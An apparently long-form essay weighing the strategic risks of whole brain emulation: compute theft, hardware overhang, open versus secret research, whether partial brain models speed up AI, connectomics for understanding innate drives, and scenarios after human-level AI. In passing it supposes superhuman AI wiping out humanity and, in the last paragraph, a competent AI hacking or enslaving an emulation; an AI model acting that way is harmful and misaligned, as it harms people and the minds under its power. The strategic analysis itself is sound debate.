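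Stealing computing time is also harder than stealing information. A spy needs to copy a file only once, while someone running an emulation on stolen chips must keep control of them for as long as it runs. The owner of 20,000 H100s would soon notice the theft. The thief can't spread the work over thousands of hacked home computers either, because the chips must exchange signals faster than those computers could.

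This protection weakens as emulations get cheaper to run. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, then in 29 years the hardware for one emulation will cost what a single chip costs now, and a thief could then hide an emulation in a small company's server room. An early emulation would therefore be safer in this respect too.

### Open or secret development

If computers can be kept secure, Eckersley and Sandberg expect openness to make emulation safer. Published methods would shorten the imitation lag. If they cut it from two years to a month, a leader with an overhang of 200,000 would get about 17,000 years of work out of its lead instead of 400,000. Competitors would still be unequal, though, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most emulations.

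If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone able to break into a data centre could run emulations there. But secrecy would also be less effective, because the same intruders could steal the software. Secrecy might keep the technology from ordinary criminals for a while, but probably not from a large state's intelligence service.

Eckersley and Sandberg cite some arguments that computers can be made secure. They tentatively recommend developing emulation with open scientific methods and free, open-source software. The recommendation is more persuasive for microscope designs and models of cell types, whose publication would help rivals catch up, than for finished emulations. Publishing a finished emulation would let any stranger run that person on a rented computer and mistreat them.

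### How partial brain models could help AI developers

Open methods would also be available to AI companies. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that this makes hastening emulation dangerous. According to the post, superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity, and a fully emulated person might be able to increase their own intelligence enough to find a way to prevent this. An unfinished project, however, would do harm. The post roughly estimates that a project that solves anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems will have moved some of the brain's abilities into a computer without producing a person who can use them well.

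The author expects a project to have good models of single neurons or patches of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) long before it has a working emulation, because some features of the brain, such as the slow changes behind learning, are much harder to measure than others. AI developers could enlarge these models, combine them with existing methods and train the result to do useful work, whether or not it resembled a human mind. One company, Flourish, already has $500 million and wants to find what one of its neuroscientists calls the brain's core algorithm.

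Let p be the chance that a project completes an emulation in time to help, and q the chance that it produces only useful parts. If B is the benefit of a complete emulation and C the harm done by the parts, the project is harmful on balance when

q × C > p × B

If the chance of completion is 5% and the chance of partial success is 50%, a complete emulation would have to do ten times as much good as partial success does harm to break even. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the author is surely right that partial success is much more likely than completion.

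An emulation project might try to keep AI developers from using its partial models in several ways, all of which the author doubts. It could work in secret, but so large an effort would probably leak over the years it would need. It could try to copy a brain without understanding any of it, but in practice it would have to build and test small models along the way. It could use machine learning to fill in whatever the scans don't show, but training rewards whatever works, and a working solution is easier to find than the human one. The result might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then drift into something stranger. Leaving out the slow changes that produce learning would give AI developers less to take, but an emulation that cannot learn would hardly be more useful than an existing AI model.

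One commenter replies that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without any help from neuroscience. Engineers can already read every number inside an AI model without understanding how it thinks, so they might learn just as little from a copied brain. The author answers that the case for emulation assumes that human brains have some decisive ability that AI still lacks. If they do, an emulation project will be the first to put that ability into a computer, where others can copy it. This is a good answer to people who hope that emulations will outdo AI, but not to those who think AI needs nothing more from the brain. The second group, however, has less reason to expect emulations to protect anyone.

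*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the harm from investing $100 million in emulation would be to bring human-level AI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of annual world spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year. Allowing for a sudden discovery, with a 20% chance per decade of an insight that saves AI developers five years, would raise the contribution of neuroscience from 3% to 10%, and the post calls even that generous.

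The two posts conflict less than they seem to. The estimate of a day is an average over research that mostly gets nowhere near an emulation, while the argument about harm concerns projects that come close. Its author accepts that AI has learned little from the brain so far, and attributes this to the limited progress of brain emulation. A small grant for microscopes could therefore be nearly harmless even if a project close to success would be very dangerous.

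In 2010 Sandberg counted the same side effect as a benefit. If emulation research produced insights that led to AI, AI would arrive early, while hardware still limited it, and people would have more time to make it safe. That reasoning depended on the computers of the time. Companies now own millions of AI chips, so there would already be a hardware overhang when an insight from brain research reached them.

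### Byrnes's case for mapping brains

Byrnes, who doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding it, nevertheless argued in 2023 that faster progress in connectomics (the mapping of the brain's connections) would reduce the danger from AI. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, which AI developers could use. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives first, because otherwise engineers may build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about people.

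Brain maps would help research on innate drives more than research on learning. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned and reveals little about how it learned. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the cortex and have already mapped a cubic millimetre of it in a mouse. They know far less about the circuits for innate drives. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a defender of connectomics describes these circuits as a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, and says researchers carefully characterise about ten groups a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would show which groups deserve study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

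The defender and the post's author agree that a project to create a true human emulation is likely to do harm. The author leans slightly toward thinking that connectomics alone might help, but fears that publishing a brain map would make partial brain models easier to build. Researchers have often said that their work would make AI much safer and only slightly more capable, and the author thinks the results have been bad enough to justify distrusting the next such promise. The defender replies that a bad record justifies examining each proposal closely, but not rejecting them all. They disagree because the author mainly wants to delay human-level AI, while the defender would risk a small acceleration to learn how to give AI decent motives.

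I think timing is the weakest part of the case for connectomics. Its defender hopes for a basic map of a human brain by 2040 or 2050, and scientists would then need years to interpret it. But the defender also thinks human-level AI will probably arrive within 20 years. Much of the benefit therefore depends on AI taking longer than the defender expects, or on maps of mouse brains, and mice may lack some human social drives.

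Byrnes, like Eckersley and Sandberg, would have scientists collect brain maps before they understand how the brain thinks. Byrnes wants to avoid helping AI developers, while Eckersley and Sandberg want more emulations at the start. Byrnes adds that if human brain maps were already stored, emulation would be much closer behind AI when somebody works out the brain's algorithms.

### If AI comes first

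The experts whose forecasts appear in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expect emulations, if anyone ever builds them, to come in the distant future, after human-level AI, or both. They also think AI could make emulation arrive sooner. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long emulation would take with the help of superhuman AI. Working out the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, testing the methods on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. The whole process would take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time and somebody spent $10 billion on equipment, but it could easily take more than a year.

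AI would shrink the overhang by shortening the wait for brain models, which gives computers less time to improve, but it would also enlarge the overhang because AI companies are buying computers very quickly. Suppose brain models would have arrived 20 years after computing was good enough, for an overhang of 1,000. If AI cuts the wait to five years, the overhang falls to about 6. But if the owner's computing capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year during those five years, the overhang is nearly 100. The capacity of newly added AI chips has recently grown at that rate. The post gives only a count of chips, based on a forecast of 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for 5,000 emulations. One can infer that these chips would strengthen the first emulation project, but only if the project can take them away from AI.

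The imitation lag would probably shrink. According to the post, advanced AI would make it almost free to trace neurons through the images, and would design better experiments. Researchers might also need to work out the rules for how neurons change only once for the whole field, because most differences between people lie in their wiring. The physical work would remain, and the world now makes only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds a year, far short of the 16,000 that a one-year scan needs. The post regards making enough of them as a modest industrial task, limited mainly by the supply of parts.

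The post does not discuss rivals, but it implies that a competitor with equally good AI could copy a scanner's design quickly and would then be held up by factories and chemistry. It might lag by one year instead of the four in the earlier example. A competitor with much worse AI could stay behind for longer, but then the leader's real advantage would be its AI.

The biggest change is that being first to build an emulation is worth less. The first emulation was expected to be valuable because only its owner could copy a skilled worker, but with AI everyone can already do that. The post argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI on price, even after engineers compress them, because a faithful copy keeps the brain's inefficiencies.

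This also suggests that states would have much less reason to race for emulation. If the loser gets 95% of what the winner gets, rushing against a careful rival is worthwhile only when the risk of disaster is below 2.5%. The arguments about dominance and war would remain, but they would apply to AI, and emulation would have little effect on the outcome.

Some reasons to build emulations would remain. Schons sees them mainly as scientific instruments that could let researchers try some experiments on a computer before using living brains, and help engineers apply the brain's solutions to other problems. People may also want emulations of themselves or of someone they love. Such demand could support an industry without giving its first company power over anyone else.

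Salamon hoped that emulation would help people build safe AI, and did not regard it as a stable end state either. If human-level AI already exists, that plan probably requires governments to stop further AI development while the emulations work. The post on the AI transition examines this case and finds that spending more on emulation now would achieve very little. It estimates that all the emulation research done before human-level AI arrives would save between two weeks and three months afterwards, and that $100 million of such research would save about 0.3 months.

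Such a small saving matters only if the halt would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and the investment saves Δ months, the probability that the saving makes the difference is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is greatest when h equals 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, it is 0.9%, but the post uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety, a 10% chance that governments could agree on a halt if so, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe if the emulations arrive in time. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of three in a million for $100 million. The 10% figures are guesses, but even if a halt were five times as likely, the reduction would be only 15 in a million.

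A halt to AI would also revive much of the race that AI had made pointless, though the post does not draw this conclusion. Data centres would have spare computing capacity, and the ban would keep the emulations' strongest competitors off the market. On the forecast for the end of 2027, whoever controlled a tenth of the world's chips could run 500 emulations of trusted experts. Governments that had just agreed to stop building AI would have to decide who was allowed to run them. They would also have to protect those emulations from existing AI systems. The post on the Orion's Arm forum suggests that a highly competent AI could hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily.
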